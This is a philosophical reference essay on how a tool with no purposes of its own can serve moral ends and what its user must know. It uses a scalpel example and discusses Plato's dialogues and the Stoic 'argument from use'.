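# Can a tool without purposes serve moral ends, and what must its user know?

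## What it means for a tool to serve an end

A tool, or instrument, is a thing through which an agent acts. Philosophers of action, ethics and technology ask how a tool, which has no purposes of its own, can contribute to a moral end such as healing the sick. They also ask what its user must know about good and bad for that knowledge to shape what the tool does.

Three people might use the same scalpel. A surgeon has a patient who cannot breathe, and no tube will pass through his mouth, so she cuts through the front of his neck into the airway to let air in. A torturer, as skilled with a blade as she is, cuts a prisoner to make him talk. A kind passer-by with no medical training finds a choking man and tries the surgeon's cut to save his life.

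Doctors call the surgeon's cut a cricothyrotomy, and its outcome depends a good deal on who makes it. According to *Difficult Airway Management in the Intensive Care Unit*, a review of the medical literature, trained people succeed about 90% of the time on injured patients in the field. The right place to cut is a small membrane just below the Adam's apple, close to the skin and with few blood vessels. The passer-by, however kind, does not know where this membrane is. Cutting too high can damage the vocal cords, and poor technique can injure the larynx or the back wall of the windpipe.

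### The tool, the people and the ends

In Christ Church, Oxford's interview *AI meets theology*, the Oxford theologian Andrew Davison defines an instrument as anything that an agent accomplishes something with or by. Davison (2024), in *Tools are for the worker*, adds that an instrument acts only because an agent moves it to act. A scalpel fits both parts of this definition because it cuts skin, but only when a surgeon moves it. It is also non-agential, meaning that it has no purposes and makes no choices.

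Some philosophers distinguish instruments from tools. In Randall Dipert's scheme, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, an instrument is a natural object that someone uses as it is, such as a stone for hammering, and a tool is one that someone has altered for the job. The distinction doesn't affect the scalpel case, so the two words can mean the same thing here. But an instrument like Dipert's stone has a user without having a maker.

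A tool's maker, if it has one, usually had some use in mind. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, treat artefacts as objects that belong to "use plans". A use plan is roughly a designer's scheme for what to do with the thing and for what purpose. Designers pass these plans on to users, who pass them on to one another. Users often depart from them, as when people put dinner plates under flowerpots. The torturer departs from the plan for the scalpel, while the passer-by tries to follow it but does so badly. So the maker's purpose does not determine which end a tool serves on a given occasion.

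The scalpel's immediate task is cutting. The surgeon cuts to open the choking man's airway, opens it so that he can breathe, and wants him to breathe so that he will live. Each of these further ends is a higher end, meaning one that the user performs the immediate task to achieve. A higher end need not be good. If a torturer cuts a prisoner to get a confession, the confession is a higher end too. A moral end is a higher end that people have moral reason to pursue, such as saving the choking man.

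A tool participates in an end when it has a part in that end but could not aim at it or reach it by itself. A scalpel, for example, cannot aim at a patient's survival or bring it about without a surgeon. If the scalpel has a part in the patient's survival when a surgeon uses it, then it participates in that end, but it is hard to say what kind of part it has.

### Three meanings of "serves"

"The scalpel serves a moral end" can mean three things. The scalpel may make a causal difference to the end (contribution), someone who aims at the end may direct the scalpel's work (direction), or the scalpel may gain some value or credit from the end (transfer). People easily infer direction from contribution and transfer from direction, but neither inference is reliable.

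A tool can contribute to an end without anyone directing it to that end. In an old story, an assassin struck at a tyrant with his sword and cut open a tumour that the surgeons had been afraid to touch, which cured him. The sword contributed to the tyrant's health as surely as any scalpel could have, but the assassin was trying to kill him. The torturer's scalpel could help a prisoner by accident in the same way.

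It makes sense to say that a tool contributes to a result when it does part of the work on which the result depends, even if a spare could have done the same work. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient by cutting an opening that lets air in, and a dozen identical scalpels lie in the drawer. The patient would have lived without the scalpel the surgeon used, because the surgeon would have picked up another, but that scalpel still contributed because it made the opening.

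Contribution also matters to people who write rules. The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Tokyo* (2016) forbids physicians to provide "any premises, instruments, substances or knowledge" to facilitate torture. A doctor who lends a scalpel that he knows will be used for torture breaks this rule even if he wants nobody hurt. The rule covers knowledge as well as instruments, and a lesson in anatomy can contribute to torture much as a scalpel can.

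People routinely use tools for good ends without the tools gaining value or credit from those ends. A surgeon trying to save a patient's life guides every cut of a disposable scalpel, then throws it away. The patient thanks the surgeon, and the hospital values the used blade less than a clean one. Someone might still hold that the scalpel has gained something, as people do when they put such objects in museums, but they would need an argument beyond the surgeon's good aim. They would also have to specify whether the scalpel gained value or credit, since things that make no choices are poor candidates for credit, though many of them have value.

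Directing a tool at an end does not guarantee that the tool contributes to it either. The passer-by wants to save the man as sincerely as the surgeon does, but if he cuts in the wrong place, the man still cannot breathe.

### What the user may know

A user can know how the tool works, including how sharp the scalpel is and how much pressure will cut through skin without going too deep. A user can know how to do the task, which is the surgeon's skill. A user can also know the situation, including whether this man really cannot breathe, whether gentler methods have failed, and whether anyone better qualified is within reach. Finally, a user can know whether the result is worth having, and worth what it takes to get.

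A tool can cause the same harm whichever kind of knowledge its user lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John may have mistaken the button for a light switch, and so not known how the device worked. He may have known that it started the treadmill but not that Mary was there. Or he may have known both and seen nothing wrong with pressing it.

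Pressing a button takes no skill, so John's case doesn't involve knowing how to do a task. Skill is also missing from the encyclopedia's list of what a person may have to be aware of to deserve blame: the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. That makes sense for blame, since someone who poisons a person clumsily is still to blame. But someone using a scalpel can fail for lack of skill, whatever else they know. *Difficult Airway Management in the Intensive Care Unit* points out that many physicians have never performed a cricothyrotomy on a patient, and may hesitate or make a mistake when they have to. The review cites NAP4, a British audit of airway emergencies, in which doctors made some of these cuts too late, never made others that the patient needed, and failed at a few because of their technique. Cutting too late is a different failure from cutting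 badly, because a doctor who waits too long may know exactly how to make the cut but misjudge the situation.

The surgeon in the example has all four. The passer-by lacks the skill and knows little about the tool except that it is sharp. He also understands the situation poorly, since he may not be able to tell whether the airway is fully blocked or whether a doctor is one floor up. He does know that the man's life is worth saving.

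The torturer knows how to use the blade, and he watches his prisoner's condition closely because a dead prisoner cannot confess. But he doesn't know whether the result is worth having. A person can study anatomy and practice his technique for years without getting any closer to knowing whether he should cut. Cases like the torturer's are real. The World Medical Association, founded shortly after the Nuremberg trials, holds that the abuse of medical knowledge continues in many parts of the world.

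A torturer who thinks the confession is worth the agony is mistaken about worth, even though he knows that he is causing the agony, which is what makes the act wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether awareness of such features is enough for blame or whether the person must also believe that the act is wrong, but the torturer is mistaken on either view. Another torturer might know that the act is vile and do it anyway, in which case he has all four kinds of knowledge, just as the surgeon does.

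Ignorance can also be the user's own fault. Suppose John threw away the booklet that explained the machines, or walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill". Most philosophers would then deny that his ignorance fully excuses him. Likewise, if the passer-by has a telephone and a minute to spare, he ought to find out whether help is near before he cuts into anyone's neck.

### When knowledge governs the use

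The torturer who knows better has knowledge that does not control what he does. Governing knowledge is knowledge that settles whether, when and how someone uses a tool, so that the use would change if the knowledge did. A working test for whether knowledge of the good governs a use is whether the use would have changed if the user had judged the end bad. This test is this reference's own and is not established in the literature. Applying it means holding the user's skill, pay, orders and situation fixed, changing only the judgement about the end, and working out whether the user would still have used the scalpel in the same way.

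Two philosophers have published similar ideas. Harry Frankfurt, in an example that Carter retells, imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill by gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction and may never touch the controls. Frankfurt holds that he is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so. According to course notes from Pomona College, Barbara Herman reads the motive of duty as mainly a "limiting condition", meaning that whatever a person wants to do, she should check whether doing it would be wrong.

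Frankfurt's driver also shows how the surgeon's belief in the value of human life can govern what she does while she is thinking about the membrane instead. Philosophers of responsibility dispute whether a belief must be conscious at the time of action to count. But a dormant belief is enough to govern her action, provided that it would have stopped her if the cut had conflicted with it.

Suppose the surgeon had judged it wrong to keep this man alive because he had clearly refused such treatment in advance. Her judgement of the end governs her use of the scalpel if she would then have put it down, but not if she would have cut anyway because she follows the protocol whatever she thinks of it. The actual patient lives in either case, and nobody watching the operation could tell which kind of surgeon she is.

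Only one of the two torturers passes the test. He believes that the confession will save his country and that this makes the cutting right, but he would have stopped had he judged the end bad. His judgement therefore governs his scalpel as fully as the good surgeon's governs hers, even though it is false. The other torturer knows that his work is vile and cuts anyway, so his judgement of the end is true but does not govern what he does. Because a false judgement is not knowledge, a user can pass the test without any knowledge of the good. For knowledge of the good to govern a tool, the user's judgement of the end must control the use and be right for good reason.

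Blame does not seem to require a "good reason" for the belief one acts on. In a case from Gideon Rosen, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man named Dorfman puts what he believes is arsenic in his wife's tea. It is arsenic, and she dies. But he bought it from a notorious liar with a record of selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so his belief was true without being knowledge. He is no less to blame for that. A true belief can lead someone to act just as well as knowledge can. Having a good reason matters over many cases, because a surgeon who merely guesses that her operations are worth doing will sooner or later perform one that is not.

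The passer-by meets this condition easily, since he picked up the scalpel only because he thought the man's life worth saving. But with only his knowledge of the good, he can decide to cut but not where or how deep, and he can hardly decide when, because he cannot read the signs. For those decisions he would also need the other kinds of knowledge, which he does not have.

Any test that relies on what would have happened can fail in odd circumstances. Imagine a surgeon who would have cut regardless of what she thought of the end, but whose colleague would have taken the scalpel from her if he had seen any doubt in her face. If she had judged the end bad, the use would have changed, but only because of her colleague. An easy repair is to require that the change come about through the user's own judgement.

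The opposite case is harder. A conscientious surgeon cuts for her patient's sake, without hesitating and without knowing that a gunman in the corridor would have forced her to cut if she had refused. Her judgement plainly governed what she did, but she would still have cut if she had judged the end bad. Frankfurt made cases with this kind of idle backup famous, and Carolina Sartorio uses a variation on them to argue that a person can be blameworthy even when she knows that she could not have done otherwise, so long as that belief does not interfere with her deliberation. The test can be good evidence of governing knowledge, but it cannot define it. The natural way to apply it here is to leave out the gunman because he played no part in what happened, and deciding what played a part already requires some grasp of what governed the use.

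## Plato's argument that tools and other assets benefit only those who know how to use them

Plato, who wrote philosophical dialogues in Athens in the fourth century BC, argued that a tool benefits its owner only if the owner knows how to use it. His main speaker is usually his teacher, Socrates. In the *Euthydemus* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924), Socrates talks to a boy named Cleinias to show two professional debaters how to encourage him to pursue wisdom.

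Socrates and Cleinias start from the common view that people are happy if they have many good things, such as wealth, health, good looks and high standing. Socrates then asks what it takes for these things to do their owner any good.

### The argument step by step

His argument runs as follows:

1. Having a thing brings no benefit unless its owner uses it.
2. Using it brings benefit only if the owner uses it rightly. Using it wrongly is worse than leaving it alone, which does neither good nor harm.
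3. In carpentry, what makes people use their materials rightly is knowledge of carpentry.
4. In the same way, what makes people use wealth, health and beauty rightly is knowledge.
5. So these things bring no benefit without wisdom. In ignorant hands they are greater evils than their opposites, and in wise hands they are greater goods.
6. So none of them is good or bad in itself. Only wisdom is good, and only ignorance is bad.

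Socrates concludes that anyone who wants to be happy should become as wise as possible.

The first premise rests on everyday cases. Food does nothing for someone who never eats it, and a carpenter gets nothing from his tools and wood if he never does any carpentry. The premise is convincing for tools and money but less so for health, because a person who is free of pain seems better off whether or not she does anything with her health.

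According to the third and fourth premises, knowledge secures right use, and Socrates treats this as a guarantee. Just before, he asked Cleinias whether he would rather go to war under a wise general or an ignorant one, and which kind of doctor he would want when ill. Cleinias chose the wise one each time, and Socrates inferred that wisdom can never err and that a wise person has no need of good luck. But Cleinias's choices show only that wisdom improves the odds of success. Even trained people fail at about one in ten emergency cuts into the airway. Nawar finds the idea that knowledge guarantees successful action puzzling in itself. Most of the argument works without the guarantee, as long as knowledge makes right use much more likely.

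### Why powerful tools are worse in ignorant hands

The fifth step claims that a foolish person is better off poor than rich. Socrates reasons that someone without sense who does less will make fewer mistakes, and so do less harm and be less miserable. He says the poor do less than the rich and the weak less than the strong, and he extends the point to the idle, the slow and people with poor sight and hearing. Assets are worse than their opposites when ignorance guides their use, he says, because they are "more capable of ministering to their evil guide".

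Socrates even includes courage and self-control among these assets, since a coward does less than a brave man. This is odd, because most people would call these traits virtues. In *Virtue and Proper Use in Plato's Euthydemus and Stoicism*, Dentsoras (2019) suggests that Socrates distinguishes true virtue, which is a kind of knowledge, from the traits that people usually praise under the same names, such as a readiness to defy death in battle. A foolish man with that readiness may well do more damage than a coward.

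A simple model, devised for this reference, makes the claim easier to check. Suppose each use of a tool does 1 unit of good with probability *p* and otherwise 3 units of harm. The expected value of a use is then *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. A tool ten times as powerful multiplies both the good and the harm by ten.

| Chance of right use | Leaving it alone | Ordinary tool | Tool ten times as powerful |
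|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −0.6 | −6 |
| 90% | 0 | +0.6 | +6 |

Below the break-even point of 75%, a person does best with no tool, less well with a weak one, and worst with a powerful one. Above it, the order reverses. Using the ordinary tool ten times has the same expected value as using the powerful tool once, which matches Socrates' point that a rich fool does both more things and bigger things.

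Socrates overstates his case when he says that people without wisdom never benefit from what they have. In the model, a user with a 60% chance of success does good more often than harm. Such people should still expect to lose on average, though even that depends on how bad the mistakes are. If a mistake did only as much harm as a success did good, the break-even point would fall to 50%.

Socrates also assumes that leaving a tool alone does no harm. That is reasonable for a carpenter, who can put down his saw and come back tomorrow, but not for a passer-by with a scalpel and a choking man in front of him. In an emergency it can be right to use a tool that one only half understands. If the man will certainly die without help, an attempt with a 60% chance of saving him is worth making.

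### Whether things that need wisdom have value of their own

The sixth step does not follow from the fifth. Even if tools bring benefit only when a wise person uses them, the benefit still depends on the tools as well as the wisdom, since a carpenter with no wood cannot make a table however much he knows. If needing something else to do good made a thing worthless in itself, wisdom would be worthless in itself too.

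Socrates therefore needs another difference between wisdom and tools, and the best candidate is that wisdom, unlike tools, cannot be misused. In the model, a perfectly wise person (with *p* at 100%) never scores below 0. She scores 0 if she has nothing to use and more if she has something. This doesn't show that wisdom is enough for a happy life, and Jones (2013) argues in *Wisdom and Happiness in Euthydemus 278–282* that Socrates neither says nor assumes here that it is.

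Scholars disagree about what Socrates means when he says that assets have no worth "in themselves". Terence Irwin takes the comparison with crafts literally. Klosko (1987) explains in *Socrates on Goods and Happiness* that Irwin thinks virtue works like a craft and produces something distinct from itself, happiness. Wealth and health are then good in the way that a carpenter's tools and supplies are good. Dentsoras points out that wisdom then also becomes good only for what it produces, and needs assets before it can produce anything. That conflicts with Socrates' claim that wisdom is good in a way that nothing else is.

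Gregory Vlastos, in *Happiness and Virtue in Socrates' Moral Theory*, thinks that Socrates is speaking in shorthand and that "neither good nor bad" means "neither good nor bad just by itself". On his reading, health is a real but small part of a wise person's happiness and no part of a fool's. His main reason is that Socrates calls health and wealth good at the start of this same conversation and again in other dialogues, so he would contradict himself if he now meant that they are never good. Dentsoras objects that Vlastos lets assets contribute to happiness independently of wisdom, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to crafts. This seems unfair, because Vlastos says that health contributes only if its owner is wise. But Vlastos does not explain how wisdom turns health into a good, which the comparison with carpentry was supposed to explain. Christopher Bobonich, who calls assets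 "dependent goods", has the same difficulty.

Julia Annas and Panos Dimas take Socrates literally, to mean that assets never become good, even for the wise. On their reading, money lets a wise person help more people and strength lets her fight better in a just war, but her happiness lies wholly in acting wisely. *Socrates the stoic?* also defends a literal reading. McCabe (2002), in *Developing the Good itself by itself*, instead thinks Socrates' main claim is that if anything besides wisdom is valuable, wisdom is the source of its value.

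Of these readings, Vlastos's is the easiest for the argument to support. The first five steps support at most the conclusion that assets are good on condition that their user is wise. To reach the literal conclusion, Socrates would need the further premise that anything that can do harm is not good even while it is doing good.

The dispute matters less for tools than for health. Vlastos points to another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, where Socrates sorts everything into good things, bad things and things in between. He counts health and wealth as good, but puts sticks, stones, walking and sailing in between, because people want them only for the sake of something else. A scalpel surely belongs with the sticks and stones. So Vlastos and Annas could agree that a scalpel has no value of its own, and would disagree only about whether the health a surgeon restores with it does.

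### From knowing carpentry to knowing what is good

The move from the third premise to the fourth is also doubtful, because "rightly" changes its meaning. A carpenter uses wood rightly when he makes a sound table, and he can do that without knowing whether anyone ought to have the table. When Socrates speaks of using wealth rightly, he means using it so that life goes well, and a person could be very good at making and spending money without knowing how to do that.

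In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. Lamb, 1927), Socrates describes a dream of a city in which genuine experts do every job and nobody can pass himself off as a doctor, pilot or general. The citizens are healthier, safer at sea and in war, and have better-made clothes and shoes. They even have true prophets. Socrates grants that these people would live according to knowledge, but he is not convinced that they would be happy.

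Socrates then asks his companion Critias which kind of knowledge would make them happy. Critias rejects skill at board games and arithmetic, thinks knowledge of health is a likelier answer, and settles on knowledge of good and evil. Socrates replies that in a city without this knowledge, doctors would still heal the sick, shoemakers would still make shoes and pilots would still save lives at sea. But the citizens could not have any of these things "well and beneficially done".

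So the experts' tools would still affect health and safety, but the city would have no assurance that the effects were for the better. In the *Gorgias*, for example, a pilot can be excellent at bringing his passengers safely into harbour without knowing which of them he has benefited by keeping them from drowning, since some may have lives that are not worth living.

Socrates cannot say what knowledge of good and evil does in this city. Doctors heal and shoemakers make shoes, so if this knowledge produces any benefit, it must do so through other people's work, and neither he nor Critias explains how. Later in the *Euthydemus*, he looks for an art that would direct the use of everything else and does not find one.

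In the *Second Alcibiades*, a shorter dialogue, Socrates makes the bolder claim that other kinds of knowledge are more likely to harm their owner than to help him if he does not also know what is best. Project Gutenberg publishes the dialogue under Plato's name as *Alcibiades II* (1999), but Plato probably did not write it. Benjamin Jowett, the Victorian translator of Plato, wrote in his preface that no modern critic would defend it as genuine, and suggested a date in the third or second century BC.

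One of Plato's examples is a man who has decided to kill the statesman Pericles. He goes to the house with a weapon but will not strike if he fails to recognise Pericles, so he is better off not knowing what Pericles looks like. Another example is a city full of good archers and flute-players, experts in war and killing, and politicians who love to talk. None of them knows when to use these skills or on whom. Alcibiades agrees that it would be a bad state, and Socrates says it would be full of lawlessness.

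In these examples, skill is one more asset that a person can misuse. This adds to the argument of the *Euthydemus*, where knowledge always contributes to right use. In the model, a torturer who studies anatomy makes his scalpel more powerful without becoming more likely to use it rightly, and because his end is bad, he does more harm.

The claim that skill without knowledge of the good does harm more often than not is hard to believe. Shoemakers who never think about what is best in life mostly make useful shoes, because their customers know they want dry feet. The claim is more plausible for war, killing and political speech, where a mistake about the goal can ruin many people and nobody later in the process is likely to correct it.

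Fox (2020), in *Complex Wisdom in the Euthydemus*, offers a way to repair the inference from carpentry to the good. Fox argues that the wisdom Socrates praises has two parts, ordinary productive knowledge and ethical knowledge, and reliably benefits people only when they have both. The passer-by has only ethical knowledge, and a torturer who thinks his work is right has only productive knowledge. Fox adds that people have to learn the parts one at a time, which is dangerous. For example, mastering the verbal skill that philosophy needs has ruined the two debaters in the *Euthydemus*.

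McCabe is more sceptical of the comparison between wisdom and craft. A craft gets its value from what it makes, so medicine matters because health does, whereas wisdom is supposed to make other things valuable. If she is right, carpentry shows that using things well takes some kind of knowledge, but it is a poor guide to what knowledge of the good would be like.

### Whether true belief would do as well

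Plato himself raised another objection to the fourth premise in the *Meno*. In the second half of the dialogue, Socrates gives a shorter version of the argument about assets and concludes that virtue is a kind of wisdom. He later says that he and Meno overlooked that true belief, as well as knowledge, can lead people to act rightly. A man who knows the road to Larissa can lead others there, but so can a man who has never travelled it and merely has a true belief about which way it goes.

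Meno asks why, in that case, anyone prizes knowledge more highly than true belief. Socrates answers by comparing true beliefs to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor, which were said to run away unless tied down. He says true beliefs do only good while they stay, but they tend not to stay long. A person ties them down by working out why they are true, and then they become knowledge.

Suppose a surgeon believes, correctly, that she should not operate on patients who have clearly refused treatment in advance, but believes it only because a colleague once told her so. Today she will decline to operate, just as a wiser surgeon would. But when a frightened family begs her to operate, she may change her mind, because she doesn't know why the rule is a good one. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing the belief before each such case would leave her with only about a 35% chance of still holding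 it after ten cases.

This is a good reason to want knowledge, but accepting it means giving up the claim that right use requires knowledge, since true belief is enough on any single occasion. Knowledge also isn't the only thing that keeps a true belief in place. A stubborn person may hold on to one she can't defend, though she would hold on to a false belief just as firmly.

### The boxing teacher

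Teachers often have no say in how their pupils use a skill, and in Plato's *Gorgias*, the famous rhetoric teacher Gorgias argues that they should not be blamed if pupils misuse it. He boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. But he admits that a pupil might use rhetoric unjustly, and compares the case to boxing. If a trained boxer beats his father or his friends, people should not hate the trainer or drive him out of the city, because he taught the boxer to defend himself against enemies and wrongdoers. Gorgias concludes that neither the trainer nor the skill is bad, and that only the pupil is to blame.

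Socrates asks what happens when a pupil who doesn't know right from wrong comes to learn rhetoric, and Gorgias says he will teach the pupil that too. Socrates then argues that someone who has learned carpentry is a carpenter and someone who has learned music is a musician, so someone who has learned justice is just. He adds that a just person never wants to act unjustly. So if Gorgias teaches justice, his pupils will never misuse rhetoric, which contradicts his earlier statement that they might.

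The answer leads Gorgias into a contradiction, which he could easily avoid by saying that he teaches speaking and leaves justice to others. His follower Polus complains that only shame kept Gorgias from saying so. The boxing trainer, who never promised to teach justice, can give the same defence. This defence is fair if the trainer had no idea what his pupil would do, but not if the pupil had told him whom he planned to attack.

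Socrates' answer also depends on the claim that whoever has learned what is just will be just. Carpentry is again a poor analogy, because a carpenter who knows how to make a sound table can still choose to make a bad one. Socrates thought that nobody knowingly chooses what is worse, so a person who knows what is good will always act on it. If so, nobody can torture while knowing that it is vile, and anyone who seems to must have lost sight of its vileness when he began. Most people find that hard to accept. If they are right, a medical school could teach surgery and ethics equally well and still produce a torturer.

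### The Stoic version

The Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens around 300 BC, shortened Plato's argument and drew a stricter conclusion. Dentsoras calls their version the "argument from use". They held that anything people can use both well and badly is neither good nor bad. People can use health, strength and money either way, so the Stoics called these things "indifferent" rather than good. By the same reasoning, neither a scalpel nor skill with one is good.

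The first sentence of this argument supplies the premise that Socrates needed for his sixth step, but it is open to an objection from Aristotle's followers, who asked why something that people can use badly can't still be good. It seems natural to say that tyrants who misuse wealth are misusing a good thing. The Stoics could reply that only what always benefits its owner should be called good. Klosko finds that standard in Plato as well, and distinguishes "strong goods", which always benefit their owners, from "weak goods", which people generally believe to be good but which do not always benefit their owners. If the Stoics and Aristotle's followers differed only over this standard, they would be disagreeing only about how to use the word "good".

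But the Stoics also held that health adds nothing to a person's happiness even when she uses it well. The argument from use can't establish this, since it relies only on the fact that health can be used badly. Dentsoras traces the claim to the Stoic view that happiness consists in thinking in agreement with nature. It is natural to prefer health to sickness, so a wise person will usually pursue health, but her happiness depends only on how she uses whatever she gets.

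Alexander of Aphrodisias, a later follower of Aristotle, objected that a flute-player needs a flute. If virtue is a skill, it should also need suitable things to work with, and having them may depend on luck. The Stoics answered that virtue, unlike other skills, can use anything well, including poverty, illness and death. For example, an injury might free someone from serving an unjust ruler. With this answer the Stoics save their theory but give up much of the comparison with crafts, since no surgeon can use a broken scalpel as well as a sharp one.

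One Stoic, Antipater of Tarsus, tried to keep the comparison by using medicine instead of carpentry. A builder who produces no house has failed, but a doctor who does everything medicine can do has practised it well even if the patient dies. He thought a virtuous person can likewise aim at health and miss it without failing at anything that matters to her happiness. Gisela Striker, whose criticism Dentsoras reports, replies that doctors do not see their work this way. A surgeon who makes a perfect cut and still loses her patient may know she did nothing wrong, but she wanted him to live and regrets that he died.

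## Plato on who can judge a tool and which art directs all the others

In his argument about assets, Socrates never says what the wise person knows. Plato worked on this problem in several other dialogues. In some he asked who can tell a good tool from a bad one, and in others which art should direct all the rest.

### The flute-player and the flute-maker

In Plato's *Republic* (trans. Shorey, 1930), Socrates argues that painters and poets know nothing about the things they depict. A painter can paint a horse's reins and bit, which a cobbler and a smith make. But Socrates says that even their makers do not know what reins and a bit should be like, and that only the horseman knows, because he uses them.

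He then generalises that for everything there are three arts: using it, making it and imitating it. The excellence of a tool, an animal or an action depends only on the use for which someone made it or nature suited it. The user has the most experience of that use, so he knows whether the tool is good. A flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well and orders the kind he wants, and the flute-maker obeys. The player has knowledge of good and bad flutes, the maker has only right belief, which he gets by listening to the player, and someone who paints pictures of flutes has neither knowledge nor right belief.

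Right belief is enough for the maker as long as the player continues to correct him. If the player moves away, the maker can keep making the same flute, but he can't tell whether a change to the design would improve it.

But users don't always know best. Plato's translator Paul Shorey quotes the poet Coleridge's remark that a groom knows more about horses than his master does. Plato could accept this, since the groom handles the horses every day and the master may only own them. Defects that don't show up in use are harder for Plato's view to handle. A surgeon can feel whether a scalpel is sharp but not whether it is sterile, and the person who tempered the steel may be the first to know that it will crack. Plato's argument shows at most that use sets the standard for a good scalpel, and a maker may still know better than the user whether a particular scalpel meets it.

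### The carpenter and the weaver

Plato gives makers a little more credit in the *Cratylus*, a dialogue about names. Socrates describes a carpenter whose shuttle, the tool a weaver uses to separate threads, breaks while he is making it. To make another, the carpenter thinks about what a shuttle is naturally suited to do, which Socrates calls the form of the shuttle, rather than copying the broken one. Thick cloth, thin cloth, linen and wool all need different shuttles, so he has to find out which kind suits each job and shape the wood to fit it, not just as he pleases. The particular piece of material matters less, since two smiths can make equally good drills from different pieces of iron.

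Socrates asks who can tell whether a piece of wood has the proper form of a shuttle, the carpenter who made it or the weaver who will use it. His companion Hermogenes picks the weaver. Similarly, a lyre-player is the best person to supervise a lyre-maker, and a steersman should supervise a carpenter making a rudder. This fits the *Republic* if the carpenter knows how to give wood a certain shape and the weaver knows which shape is worth giving it.

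Socrates thinks names are tools too, which people use to teach each other and to tell things apart. A lawgiver makes names, and a dialectician, someone skilled in asking and answering questions, judges them as their expert user.

### Knowing a good flute and knowing whether to play

An expert user can know how a tool works and how to do the task without knowing whether the task is worth doing. A flute-player who can pick out the best flute in the shop may still play it all night next door to a dying man. Although scalpels are not made for torture, a torturer would choose the same scalpel from a tray as a surgeon and give its maker the same orders, because his bad purpose does not make him a worse judge of blades.

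Plato seems to have noticed a similar gap. Shorey's notes cite a passage in the *Laws*, Plato's last long dialogue, where a competent judge of a work of art must know what it is, whether it is right and, separately, whether it is good.

A broader view of "use" could close the gap. People use scalpels to cut, but they cut to operate, and operate to restore health. If all of this belongs to the scalpel's use, a complete judge of scalpels would have to know what health is for. Socrates follows a chain of this kind in the *Euthydemus*.

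### The search for an art that uses everything

In Plato's dialogue, Socrates and the boy Cleinias have already agreed that people benefit from assets only if they have wisdom, and now they ask what kind of knowledge this wisdom is. Even if they could turn rocks into gold, it would do them no good unless they knew how to use the gold. The same goes for money-making and medicine. Even the power to make people immortal would be worthless without knowing how to use immortality. So they look for a kind of knowledge that covers both how to make something and how to use it.

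Tarrant (2003), in *Plato's Euthydemus and a Platonist Education Program*, traces this demand to the earlier argument. There, Socrates relied both on knowing how to get things, such as health or safety at sea, and on knowing how to use them well, but he then spoke as if these were one kind of knowledge. In the second search, the two are separate again.

Most of the candidates fail because their makers cannot use what they make. Lyre-makers make lyres, but playing them is a different art. Cleinias has seen speech-writers who cannot use their own speeches, while other people use them well but could not have written them. Socrates then suggests generalship, and Cleinias rejects that too. A general hunts people, he says, and hunters do not know how to use their catch. Hunters and fishermen hand it over to cooks. Geometers and astronomers, who hunt for truths, hand over their discoveries to dialecticians.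 A general who has captured a city or an army hands it over to politicians. (Socrates is telling all this to his friend Crito, who doesn't believe that a boy could have said anything so clever.)

The search therefore leads to the art of the statesman or king. Generals and other experts hand over their products to him, because he alone knows how to use them. Socrates compares this art to a helmsman who steers the city alone and makes everything in it useful.

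This chain of handovers sometimes ends with a patient rather than a ruler. A toolmaker hands a scalpel to a surgeon, who uses it to save a man from choking. The man then has to decide what to do with the life she saved. He needs to know how to use it more than anyone else does, but he may not know.

Socrates next asks what the kingly art produces, as medicine produces health and farming produces food. It might make the citizens rich, free and united, but he and Cleinias have agreed that nothing is good except knowledge, so these results are neither good nor bad. To benefit the citizens, the art must make them wise. It doesn't teach them shoemaking or carpentry, and the only other thing it could teach is itself. Socrates suggests that it makes people good, but he cannot say what they would be good at, unless it is making other people good, who would make others good in turn. He compares the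 search to a labyrinth, because just when they thought they had reached the end, they were back at the beginning.

### The regress, premise by premise

The argument rests on six premises:

1. The kingly art benefits people.
2. An art benefits people only by producing something good.
3. Nothing is good except knowledge.
4. The knowledge that the kingly art produces is not shoemaking, carpentry or any other ordinary craft.
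5. Apart from the ordinary crafts, the only knowledge it could produce is the kingly art itself.
6. To say what an art is knowledge of, one has to say what it produces.

The first three premises imply that the kingly art produces knowledge, and the next two imply that this knowledge is the kingly art itself. Given the sixth premise, the kingly art is then knowledge of how to produce the kingly art. It could be taught to any number of people without any of them learning anything else from it.

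Socrates states most of these premises but assumes the sixth. He could avoid the conclusion by giving up the first and admitting that the kingly art benefits nobody, but then it would not be the knowledge he was looking for. The more promising replies deny one of the other premises.

### Knowledge of the good

In an earlier part of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates say that the greatest thing anyone can learn is "the idea of good", which makes just acts and everything else useful. Someone who knew everything except this, he says, would gain nothing from that knowledge.

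This reply contradicts the sixth premise, because it identifies the highest knowledge by its subject and leaves open what that knowledge produces. Geometry is similar, since Cleinias himself says that the real work of geometers is to discover truths, not just to make diagrams. If this is right, the kingly art can also be knowledge of something it does not make.

Socrates also warns against defining the good in a circle. Most people think the good is pleasure, he says, but they have to admit that some pleasures are bad. More sophisticated people think it is knowledge, but when asked which knowledge, they end up saying "knowledge of the good", which does not help someone who wanted to know what the good was. The highest knowledge can still be called "knowledge of the good", as long as the good is not also said to consist in having that knowledge. The search in the *Euthydemus* runs into much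 the same trouble, because Socrates and Cleinias allow nothing but knowledge to be good and then ask what the knowledge is for.

But Socrates does not say what the good is. He admits that nobody knows it adequately, declines to pass off his opinions as knowledge, and compares the good to the sun, whose light lets eyes see. Shorey thinks that Plato deliberately refused to reduce the good to a formula, and cites G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century philosopher who argued that "good" is indefinable. People can recognise many good things without a definition, but a surgeon and a torturer who believes in his cause may both claim to recognise the good, and someone has to give reasons to show which of them is mistaken. Socrates also asks for more than recognition. He compares people who have true opinions without understanding to blind men who happen to take the right road, and does not want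 such people in charge of a city.

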